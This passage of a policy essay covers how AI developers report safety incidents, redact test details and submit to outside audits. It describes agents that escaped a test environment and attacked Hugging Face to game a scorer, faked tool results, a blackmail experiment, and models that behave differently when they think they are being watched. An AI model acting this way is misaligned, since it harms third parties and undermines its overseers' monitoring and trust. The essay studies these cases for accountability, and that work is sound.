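The scope was also narrow. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' further attacks on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned fixes. They also didn't examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, which might have included the Australian health portal that California cites in its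 lawsuit. METR had earlier proposed a fuller investigation, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder, this would take weeks or months.

Even so, the outside account adds information about the agents' motives. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that wants to fool the scorer. But an AI agent did the classification, and the investigators had no time to check it closely.

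A methodology appendix explains how the investigators sorted messages, searched transcripts and reconstructed times. It describes 12 searches of the full set of transcripts and mentions earlier ones that the investigators "no longer recall". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) acknowledges that the appendix left out their prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. That may be true of the quoted messages and reasoning, but the figure of 700 attackers depends on how a model labelled the transcripts, and a differently worded prompt might have given another number. Publishing the prompts would let others see what the model counted as taking part.

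### Why a raw count of incidents misleads

The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how hard it looks:

reported incidents ≈ runs × share reviewed × incident rate × chance that a review catches an incident

Suppose two companies each carry out a million runs, and their reviews catch 90% of the incidents in the runs they examine. Company A has one incident per 100,000 runs and reviews everything, so it reports about nine. Company B has five per 100,000 but reviews only a random 5% of its runs, so it reports about two. Company B looks safer, although its agents cause five times as many incidents.

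If regulators or customers punished Company A for its higher number, it could improve its record by reviewing fewer runs. Dividing reported incidents by reviewed runs mostly corrects this, giving Company A 0.9 incidents per 100,000 reviewed runs and Company B about 4.

The correction works only if the reviewed runs are typical. Anthropic reviewed runs in which internet access was possible, so its rate of one in 23,500 doesn't apply to all its tests. Companies also need to estimate how many incidents their reviews miss. They could hide known examples among ordinary transcripts and count how many the reviewers find. For example, an early search for deception in the Hugging Face transcripts missed the faked tool results, and a later search found at least 96.

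Companies should also explain what they count as one incident. Anthropic grouped six runs into three incidents, while the attack by about 700 OpenAI agents counts as one.

### What an incident report should contain

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Timeline | When the incident began and ended, the first alert, each decision to continue or stop, and when those affected, the authorities and the public learned of it |
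| Exposure | Which systems and data the agents reached, for how long, and who hasn't yet been contacted |
| Conditions | The model and checkpoint, instructions, tools, network access, and which safeguards were off |
| Detection | Who or what noticed, and which earlier signs the company missed |
| Near misses | Failed attempts, and escapes that did no harm |
| Denominators | Runs carried out, runs reviewed and runs affected, with an estimate of how many cases the review would miss |
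| Cause | What the evidence establishes and what remains a guess |
| Fixes | What is finished, what is planned and by when, and who tested each fix |
| Outside check | Who carried it out, what they saw, and which questions they couldn't examine |
| Corrections | What changed since the first version, with dates |

A company won't have all this in the first week, so it can publish a short notice with the dates, the exposure and whatever it knows about the cause, followed by a full report. OpenAI did roughly this on 21 July and 26 August.

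Companies need to report fixes with particular care, because they may believe they have solved a problem when they haven't. After the compromise in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store and blocked the route the agents had used. Less than 48 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents used it to reach the internet by another route. On 7 July, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it had fixed the flaw.

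OpenAI's August report also makes it hard to tell which fixes are finished. Its "Changes made" section lists both existing controls and ones the company "is developing", such as a tool to shut down tests across the company. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is useful evidence if true, but testing it was outside the METR and Redwood investigators' remit. An outsider could check it by running the monitor on the old transcripts and counting its warnings and false alarms.

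### What a report on internal use should contain

Anthropic's risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, are the closest thing to a regular public report on internal use. The August edition is 186 pages long and covers an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The August report also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the company's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons didn't cover these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. During those 11 months, a system card could have accurately described the public product's safeguards without revealing this gap.

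But a regular report can't replace prompt incident reports. The August edition covered the period to 15 July, eight days before Anthropic began the review that uncovered its three breaches. If the company had held the news for the next edition, the affected organisations might have waited months to learn of the breaches.

A regular report on internal use should cover:

- every highly capable model in use inside the company, including research models with no planned release, and whether any of them produce training data for other models
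- what agents may do without approval, especially whether they can start other agents or change the systems that monitor them
- how much the company uses them, measured in runs or hours
- what share of that activity the company monitors, and how quickly people respond to alerts
- which safeguards were off, for whom and for how long
- incidents and near misses, with the number of runs reviewed
- what has changed since the previous report

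The item on training data comes from a gap in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said it didn't intend to release its research model, but the investigators couldn't examine whether the model had influenced released models indirectly, for example by generating training data that passed on some of its behavior.

A company can report how its monitoring performed against its own targets. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour. In the most serious cases, it expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If the monitors raised 200 serious alerts in a quarter and staff resolved 150 in time, OpenAI could publish those numbers and say whether staff paused the work in the other 50 cases. On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert and responders found the cause, but the test kept running. A report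 that listed only the number of alerts would not have shown that the test continued.

Developers must send internal-use summaries to California and New York. They could also publish a version that leaves out details that would help an attacker but still gives the share of activity monitored, the response times and the periods when safeguards were off.

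## Reasons for withholding test details, and ways to meet them

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details of their safety tests, such as the steps of a working cyberattack or the answers to a test they want to reuse. These reasons rarely apply to basic facts such as which system ran, how many times it ran, and how often it failed. When a detail has to stay private, the developer can usually publish a sample, a later version, or an outsider's statement about what was left out.

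### Details that could help attackers

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a detailed report can create information hazards and attention hazards. An information hazard is content that an attacker could use directly, such as a correct answer to a question about a dangerous virus. An attention hazard is content that gives people an idea they might not otherwise have pursued.

In practice, developers withhold details only partly for security reasons. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for one of its five redactions and intellectual property for the other four. Anthropic's report concerned sabotage by the model itself, so a report on biological weapons would probably need more safety redactions.

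The case for withholding test details is strongest before a flaw is fixed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review in which METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report. They published only a broad summary on 22 October, by which time OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards. Publishing more detail before the fixes could have shown attackers how to get around the monitoring.

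This reason justifies withholding attack code, dangerous answers, methods for defeating safeguards and the location of unfixed flaws, but not the agent's success rate or the number of runs. A score could conceivably be an attention hazard, but that argument is weak when the developer already advertises its model's hacking ability.

### Tests that leak into training data

A public test loses value once models have seen its questions or answers in training. OpenAI gave this reason when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix problems in real software. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that leading models had seen some of the problems before.

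The same audit is also evidence against secrecy, because it found mistakes in the test. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. These mistakes remained even though OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix problems in an earlier version.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some demand more than the instructions ask for, while others are vague or misleading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions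 from the projects' change histories. Keeping the questions secret might not have prevented this, because the models could access the solutions during the test.

Broken tasks can make a dangerous model look safe. If 30% of tasks reject every correct answer, a model that solves all the others scores only 70%. If the developer had set its danger threshold at 75%, no model could reach it, however capable. OpenAI warns that faulty evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

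Private tests have mistakes too. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps most of the problems in FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics test, private. Its June 2026 update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Few outsiders could have found these errors. But public access doesn't guarantee quick corrections, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified came 18 months after the test's release.

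A developer can protect a test and still let others examine it by splitting the tasks:

1. Write one pool of tasks, for example 500, and choose 50 at random to publish with their answers and grading rules.
2. Keep the other 450 private and report scores on both sets.
3. Let outside reviewers pick a random sample of the private tasks and check them for mistakes.
4. Replace some private tasks regularly and publish the old ones.

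Comparing the two scores helps detect leaks. If a new model scores 90% on the public tasks and 70% on the private ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the model has probably been exposed to the public tasks. With only 50 public tasks, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The reviewers can check a random sample of the private tasks. If they check 60 and find 18 broken, the 95% confidence interval for the share of broken tasks in the whole set is about 20% to 43%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the scores are unreliable. A developer could also run a private test inside secure hardware, so that neither the tester nor the model's owner sees the other's material.

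### Trade secrets and rivals

Companies treat many details of how they train and run their models as trade secrets. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that Anthropic had redacted details of its data filtering, training methods and internal research. METR agreed that competitors could plausibly benefit from the redacted details.

Cotra supports the companies' premise that rivals read these documents closely. She says researchers at AI companies study one another's papers, system cards and risk reports to learn about practical problems such as monitoring. But she sees this as a reason to publish more, because companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share such information privately. Public reports are therefore the main way they learn each other's safety methods.

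Publishing a method that makes a model more capable gives rivals a commercial advantage. Publishing a method for catching misbehaving agents may do so too, but other companies' customers and the public also benefit if it spreads. Companies therefore have a much stronger claim to keep the first kind of method private, although some techniques serve both purposes.

Companies also worry about the evaluators themselves. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cited two people familiar with talks between evaluators and Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. The article does not report any such leak.

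The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The evaluator METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers, who try to break into a company's systems with its permission.

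Restrictions on staff have a drawback, because few organisations can do this work. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise in early 2026. If a ban on working for several developers at once applied to whole organisations instead of individual employees, METR couldn't repeat that exercise with staff embedded at all four companies.

The risk of leaks to rivals justifies limiting who sees a secret, but not letting the company edit the evaluator's conclusions. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

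Another of Reuters' sources noted that secrets and evidence of risk can overlap. For example, a company might need to reveal how it trained a model to explain why the model lies. It could instead describe the behaviour, report how often it occurs, and publish an evaluator's judgement of whether the undisclosed training method explains it.

### Legal liability

Publishing claims about safety carries legal risk, although Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention liability in their replies to Reuters. California's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's public descriptions of its secure test environments, and the state would have had less material for its case if the company had promised less.

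Legal risk is a reason to publish narrower claims, which usually means giving more detail. "The agent deleted no files outside its folder in 400 runs of these tasks" is easier to defend than "our agent respects your files", because the developer can support it with records and customers are less likely to misunderstand it. The good-faith exemptions in California's and New York's laws reduce the risk further.

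Withholding test details gives developers limited legal protection, since a state can demand internal records once it investigates. Brundage and colleagues propose targeted legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established good practice. They want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible for harm.

### Time before a launch

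McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often write model reports on tight commercial schedules, with several internal teams or outside evaluators working under intense pressure. That pressure makes errors more likely, which is a reason not to demand a very long report on launch day.

Most of the facts readers need already exist by launch. Testers had to choose a checkpoint, a harness and a number of runs before they could start, and software can copy those settings into a report. Reading transcripts, comparing conditions and explaining unexpected results takes longer. A developer could publish the settings, main results and known weaknesses at launch, and give a date within the next month or so for the rest.

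If the staff had no time to write down what the results meant, they may not have had time to think about what they meant either. Readers should know about this lack of time before they trust the decision to release the model.

### Other people's data

A developer may hold records that belong to someone else. Transcripts of real work can contain a customer's emails, and a partner may have supplied the test under a confidentiality agreement. Reuters notes that technology companies typically bar the firms they work with from sharing confidential information without consent. One evaluation contract it saw applies this restriction to evaluators' reports.

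Customer confidentiality rarely prevents a developer from reporting tests in simulated environments, because the customers there are fictional. When reporting on real use, the developer can publish counts, remove names, or recreate the case with invented data. For example, if an agent sent a hospital's patient list to the wrong address, the developer could report the agent's permissions, its mistaken reasoning and the number of similar cases without identifying the hospital or any patient.

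Removing names may not hide a customer's identity if only one customer fits the description. In that case, the developer should either ask the customer to approve a summary or show the record to an outsider who can confirm what happened. The developer can also avoid many disputes with partners by agreeing with them, before a test, on which results it may publish.

### The fear of looking worse

A company that reports its failures can look more dangerous than one that reports nothing. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed the gap in its bioweapon filters and raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web led with the filters, while most other coverage led with the higher risk rating.

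The press can also misread a test. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model read a fictional user's emails, learned that he was having an affair and planned to shut it down, and threatened to expose the affair. Most coverage didn't emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had blocked the model's other options one by one. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, said he had wanted a demonstration that was "as shockingly harmful as possible", so journalists weren't entirely to blame for the headlines.

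This fear also affects what evaluators publish. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the four participating companies. It also let any company that had not yet approved the use of its confidential information leave without public notice. These terms probably made it easier for companies to take part, but readers couldn't tell whether a company had left because of what METR found.

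A developer embarrassed by a finding should publish it with context, such as how hard the testers tried to cause the failure and how other models did on the same test. If all developers reported the same items on the same dates, silence would attract more attention than an ordinary failure. The best argument for a common legal duty to report is that no company can create those conditions alone.

Silence can also backfire. Hugging Face told the public about the July break-in five days before OpenAI did.

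### Redaction statements

A redaction statement tells readers whether a developer removed material from a report and whether the removal affects its conclusions. METR has developed the most detailed public method for checking one. It compares the complete report with the public version and asks four questions:

- Scope: how much did the company remove, and what kind of material was it?
- Justification: does the company's stated reason fit the material?
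- Balance: does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
- Materiality: does the missing material bear on any of the evaluator's disagreements with the report?

In its review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, METR found that one passage redacted as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. It thought the label "public safety" should also have mentioned operational security, and concluded that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. But it accepted all five redactions on balance and said the hidden material had little influence on its conclusions.

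Anthropic marked the redactions in its earlier pilot report where they occurred, and METR confirmed this. That gave readers some assurance that the company hadn't quietly changed other passages. Such a statement should also name the version it covers. METR (2026), for example, published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the Opus 4.6 report.

A short list of what was withheld is often more informative than a general statement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR explains that this was a subjective judgement, and that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note. After METR evaluated GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato told a reader what the public report left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning,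 and context about an interim report. The reply took a few lines and revealed nothing confidential.

Redaction statements have a larger gap, because they cover only what someone wrote and then removed. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have included other information that it had shared privately. That information included problems with Anthropic's experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Readers learned of these problems only because METR mentioned them. Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at such tasks than Anthropic had reported. The mistake made the model look more dangerous, but it still slightly raised METR's expectation that other experiments had undetected problems.

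Evaluators should therefore also ask what the company knows that wasn't in the draft. They should be free to say that a redaction exists even when they can't describe it. In the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing.

### Delayed and tiered disclosure

Some test details need to be withheld only for a time. A security flaw stops being useful to attackers once users have installed the fix, and a test no longer needs protection once the developer retires it. Because a temporary delay can easily become permanent, the developer should name the event that will allow publication and a date by which it will publish or explain the delay.

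Other details may remain dangerous for years. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. They suggest showing especially sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, and using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive to share. But the analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation made serious mistakes, so a person with access should check such summaries against the originals.

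Vetted researchers can help the public only if they are allowed to publish a conclusion. They should say what they were shown, who chose it, and whether they disagree with the company. The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* argues that companies should be free to correct errors and identify security risks, but that a dispute over wording shouldn't keep a finding from being published. It also suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to remove.

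Giving test details only to a regulator can leave the public just as uninformed. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the Trump administration decided not to publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Even some AI companies worried that they didn't know enough about the process to join it. If a government keeps its methods secret, the public has little basis for trusting its approval of a model. The government could at least publish the questions it asked and whether the company answered them.

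### One hazardous test in three versions

Imagine a company that tests whether its agent can take over the office network of a simulated water utility. The company runs 30 tasks ten times each without its safeguards, then repeats them with the safeguards on. It prepares three versions of the report:

| Item | Public version | Vetted researchers' version | Regulator's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the agent take over the network without human help? | Same | Same, with the full threat assessment |
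| System | Checkpoint, harness version, types of tool, time limit and reasoning setting | Adds harness code, without attack tools | Adds access to rerun the test |
| Elicitation | Types of method tried and staff hours spent | Adds prompts, to read on company premises | Adds a copy of the prompts |
| Tasks | Number, difficulty in expert hours, one harmless retired example | Ten tasks the researchers pick at random, without solutions | All tasks and solutions |
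| Result without safeguards | Full control in 36 of 300 runs (12%, interval 9 to 16%); all successes came from six tasks | Adds results for each task | Same as the researchers' version |
| Result with safeguards | Full control in 3 of 300 runs (1%, interval 0.3 to 2.9%) | Adds the general reason each safeguard failed | Adds the exact methods and progress on fixes |
| Standard set in advance | Limit access to approved customers if the rate without safeguards exceeds 5% | Same | Adds the dated record of the decision |
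| Transcripts | Plain summaries of one success and one failure | All 39 successes and 60 other runs picked at random, with attack code removed | All 600 |
| Flaws in real software | Two found; the company has told the makers and will publish details after the fixes, or explain the delay by 1 June | Type and severity, after the fixes | Product names and progress on fixes, immediately |
| Mistakes in the test | Two of the original 32 tasks rejected correct solutions, so the company removed them before scoring | Adds descriptions of both tasks | Adds both tasks in full |

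The public version ends with this statement:

> To prevent attacks, we removed solutions, attack code, methods that defeated our safeguards and the names of two software products. We removed our prompts because they are trade secrets. These removals do not change the reported results. We paid three outside researchers to examine the material listed above. They agree with our conclusion that access should be limited, but think our tasks are easier than attacking a real utility.

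All three versions give the same results. The public version shows that the agent crossed the company's danger threshold and that the safeguards stopped most of the attacks, but it doesn't explain how to carry out an attack.

The researchers can also check the scoring. If 5% of the runs the grader scored as failures were actually successes, a random sample of 60 transcripts from those runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such error. Reading every reported success matters because there are only three with the safeguards on, and a random tenth of all the transcripts would miss all three about 73% of the time.

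The regulator can rerun the test and follow up on the two software flaws, which the researchers can't do. The company must still protect the regulator's copy, because it contains everything an attacker would want.

### Telling a justified redaction from a convenient one

Companies in other industries have hidden safety evidence because it was bad for business. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients faced a higher risk of heart problems. Readers of an AI safety report can often judge whether a company's reason for withholding text fits what is missing, even without seeing the text.

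The clearest warning sign is a redaction that depends on the result. Suppose the company in the example published the 1% rate with safeguards but withheld the 12% rate without them, citing security. An attacker couldn't learn how to break into anything from either number. If the company would have published a rate of zero, it should publish the 12% rate too. Readers can look for the same pattern across several reports. For example, a developer might call its benchmarks confidential only when a model does poorly on them.

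A justified redaction removes only what its reason requires. The danger of revealing attack code doesn't justify withholding the number of test runs, nor does a trade secret in a training method justify withholding the failure rate. If a company gives one vague reason for removing a whole chapter, readers should want an outsider to confirm that the company couldn't have published any of it. A redaction should also last only as long as its reason applies, so a company that withholds details because a flaw is unfixed should publish them after the fix.

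It is harder to judge whether the missing material affects the conclusion. METR found that some redactions in Anthropic's pilot report were both material to its assessment and appropriate. Anthropic had removed estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into training Claude Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. This information supported the claim that the newer models weren't dramatically more capable, but it would have been useful to competitors. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in its public report that it had shared such an estimate with METR, along with some details of the difference between the two models. Readers still couldn't check the calculation, but they knew which part of the argument depended on METR's judgement.

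## Matching the outside check to the claim

An outside check is of little use unless it could show that the claim is wrong. Many safety claims are too vague to be disproved, so an auditor often has to start by getting the company to restate them more precisely. The auditor can then choose the access needed, which may range from a folder of old transcripts to several years inside the company.

Suppose a system card says, "Our internal agents operate under comprehensive monitoring." Nobody can test this, because "comprehensive" has no agreed meaning. The auditor should ask which agents and dates the sentence covers, what counts as monitoring, and what finding would make it false. The company might answer, "From 1 July to 30 September, our monitor read at least 99% of the agent runs on company computers within an hour." An auditor who finds that the monitor read only 90% within an hour has refuted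 that claim. If the company won't commit to a testable claim, readers should give the original sentence little weight.

Most checkable claims concern a test result, coverage, a process or an absence:

| Kind of claim | Example | Suitable check | What the auditor needs | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | "The agent charged customers without asking in 4% of runs" | Run the test again or re-score the transcripts | Checkpoint and harness, or transcripts and grading rules | Whether the test resembles real use |
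| Coverage | "We monitor all internal use" | Compare the monitor's logs with an independent count of runs | Logs, plus computing or billing records | Whether the monitor notices bad behaviour |
| Process | "We followed our framework" | Read dated records and interview staff | Decision records and people from several teams | Whether the framework is strict enough |
| Absence | "The model never tried to disable monitoring" | Search all transcripts and read a random sample | The full set of transcripts | Whether it happens rarely, or will happen later |

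One sentence can combine several of these kinds of claim. "Our monitoring of all internal use found no sabotage" is a claim about both coverage and the absence of sabotage. Finding no sabotage means little if the coverage was poor.

### Test results

Re-scoring the company's transcripts takes fewer resources than rerunning the test, and it catches failures that the grader marked as successes. But the auditor sees only the transcripts the company supplies, so re-scoring can't reveal that the company ran the test five times and reported the best batch. A fresh run avoids that problem. It can also expose a misconfigured test, if the auditor has the right checkpoint and harness and can confirm that the released product uses them.

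Repeating the test will rarely give the same figure. If the flight-booking agent charged customers without asking in 4 of the company's 100 runs and 9 of the auditor's 100, the results are still compatible, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time even if the agent hadn't changed. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 4% from a true rate of 9%, the company and the auditor would each need nearly 400 runs. They should agree beforehand how many runs to do and how large a gap would count as a contradiction.

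### Coverage

To check whether a company monitors all its internal use, an auditor needs a count of runs from a source other than the monitoring system, such as computing or billing records. If those records contain 1,000,000 runs and the monitor's log contains 970,000, the company missed 30,000. The auditor should then find out who started them, because scattered logging faults would matter much less than one research team whose agents ran unmonitored.

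The auditor can also start harmless runs from randomly chosen teams and machines, without warning the staff who operate the monitor. If 60 such runs all appear in the log, the auditor can be 95% confident that the monitor receives at least 95% of similar runs.

A monitor can check every transcript and still miss bad behaviour. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched old training transcripts with a monitor that it had improved using lessons from its own investigation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The earlier version would presumably have caught fewer cases in the same transcripts. MINT Research also quotes Anthropic as saying it has "not quantified the effectiveness" of its process for screening training environments, which missed some problems until it was too late to avoid training on them. Developers who make a claim about coverage should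 therefore also report the share of known bad cases that the monitor catches, which an auditor can measure by planting examples.

### Process

Suppose a company's framework requires its safety team to review test results before a launch. The auditor picks a launch and compares the dates of the results, the review and the decision, then asks the people who ran the tests whether anyone objected and whether the review changed anything. Dates are more convincing if they come from systems that the safety team can't edit, because staff can write up a missing review afterwards.

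Documents alone are a poor basis for this kind of check. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Staff can explain which documents matter and how people really make decisions.

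Even a clean result shows only that the company followed its own rules. If the framework requires only "appropriate review", almost any meeting would meet that requirement.

### Absence

An auditor can disprove a claim of absence with a single transcript but can't prove it by sampling. A sample can only put a limit on how common the behaviour is. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of transcripts, the chance that *n* randomly drawn transcripts include at least one case is:

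1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 1,000 transcripts, a reviewer must read ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000, transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Dividing three by the rate gives a good approximation for any rare behaviour, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 transcripts.

If the auditor reads 3,000 transcripts and finds nothing, they can conclude that the behaviour probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. A company with 10 million runs a year could still have thousands of cases. Rarer events can require a much larger sample. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests found that only six of 141,006 runs broke into real systems. An auditor would have had to draw about 55,000 runs at random, or 39% of the total, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six.

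These numbers assume that every transcript is equally likely to be selected, which fails if the company picks the sample, even if it is honest. Suppose the company has a million transcripts, of which 1,000 show the behaviour. One research team keeps its 100,000 transcripts in a separate system, and these include 900 of the cases. If the company forgets that system, the auditor draws from a set where the rate is 1 in 9,000. The chance that a sample of 3,000 transcripts includes at least one case falls from 95% to 28%. The auditor should therefore obtain a complete list of runs, compare its length with the computing records, and choose the run numbers with a random number generator.

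Sampling shortcuts can weaken a check in a similar way. An auditor might pick 30 days of the year at random and read 100 transcripts from each, which also makes 3,000. But if all the cases happened on three days, perhaps because of one faulty test environment, the sample has only about a 23% chance of including any of those days.

The result is also weaker if the reader, whether a person or an AI, misses cases. A reader that recognises only half of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 transcripts, and the auditor needs about 6,000 transcripts to get back to 95%. If the model hides the behaviour so well that the reader never recognises it, no sample is large enough. A sensible compromise is to run an automated search over every transcript, read everything it flags, and have people read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many cases the search missed.

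Another problem arises when the transcripts come from tests but the claim is about real use. If a model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 real runs but only 1 of 20,000 test runs, a sample of 3,000 test transcripts has about a 14% chance of including a case. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same but varied who the model appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI lab employees. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

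Chiodo's answer is to sample the model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't help people anticipate problems. Both are right, but about different claims. Random samples of real runs are the best evidence that the model has not done something, but showing that it would not do it also requires testing situations that haven't come up yet.

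### Three levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three access levels. Each combines access to the model, information about it and time. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full one.

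| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Query several checkpoints, including versions without training to refuse; read the reasoning; switch filters off | Also train the model further on the evaluator's own data and see the probability of each word it might write | Also view and change its internal calculations |
| Information | Outline of the training data, system prompt, tools, safeguards, and statements about the company's own tests | Also detailed test methods and settings | Also full test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data and the harness design |
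| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Even larger jumps, especially if the release depends on the results |

Deeper access can make up for a small number of runs. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering "yes" to a dangerous request. A black-box evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes", whereas a grey-box evaluator could read the probability from a single query. Reading the probability this way works for short answers but not for an agent's run of several hundred actions. Extra training can also bring out abilities that a model normally conceals, so a low capability score is more convincing when the model has had that training.

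The EU's Code of Practice sets standards for "appropriate" access but doesn't define them in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to these standards. They read AL1 as the minimum for companies that sign the code, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 as going beyond it, though other readings are possible. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is usually too short to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

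More access also creates risks for the company. For example, evaluators who see word probabilities may work out details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks at AL2 with existing measures, such as running the model on the company's servers and giving each evaluator only the information the role requires. They note that no outside evaluators had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

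These levels suit claims about test results. They don't include the company's logs of internal use, so even an AL3 evaluator couldn't check whether the company monitors all its agents.

### Four levels of assurance about a company

Brundage and colleagues address that wider question with AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a company can give. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI, cofounded AVERI, a nonprofit think tank. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes its aim as making outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal.

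The main reason for auditing whole companies is that an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve the public product while a research model inside the company has broader permissions. The company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that is safe in a chat window might be dangerous in an agent's harness. Protecting the product also does little good if thieves can copy the model's weights.

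| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Scope | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems and wider company practices | In principle, everything the company does | Everything, including the computing hardware |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions, some documents, key staff | Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, unredacted safety cases, staff from several teams | White-box access, training data, safety-related internal messages, the right to examine anything | Tamper-evident logs of all systems, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams |
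| What auditors take on trust | Most of what the company tells them | That the areas they sample are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied encryption |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
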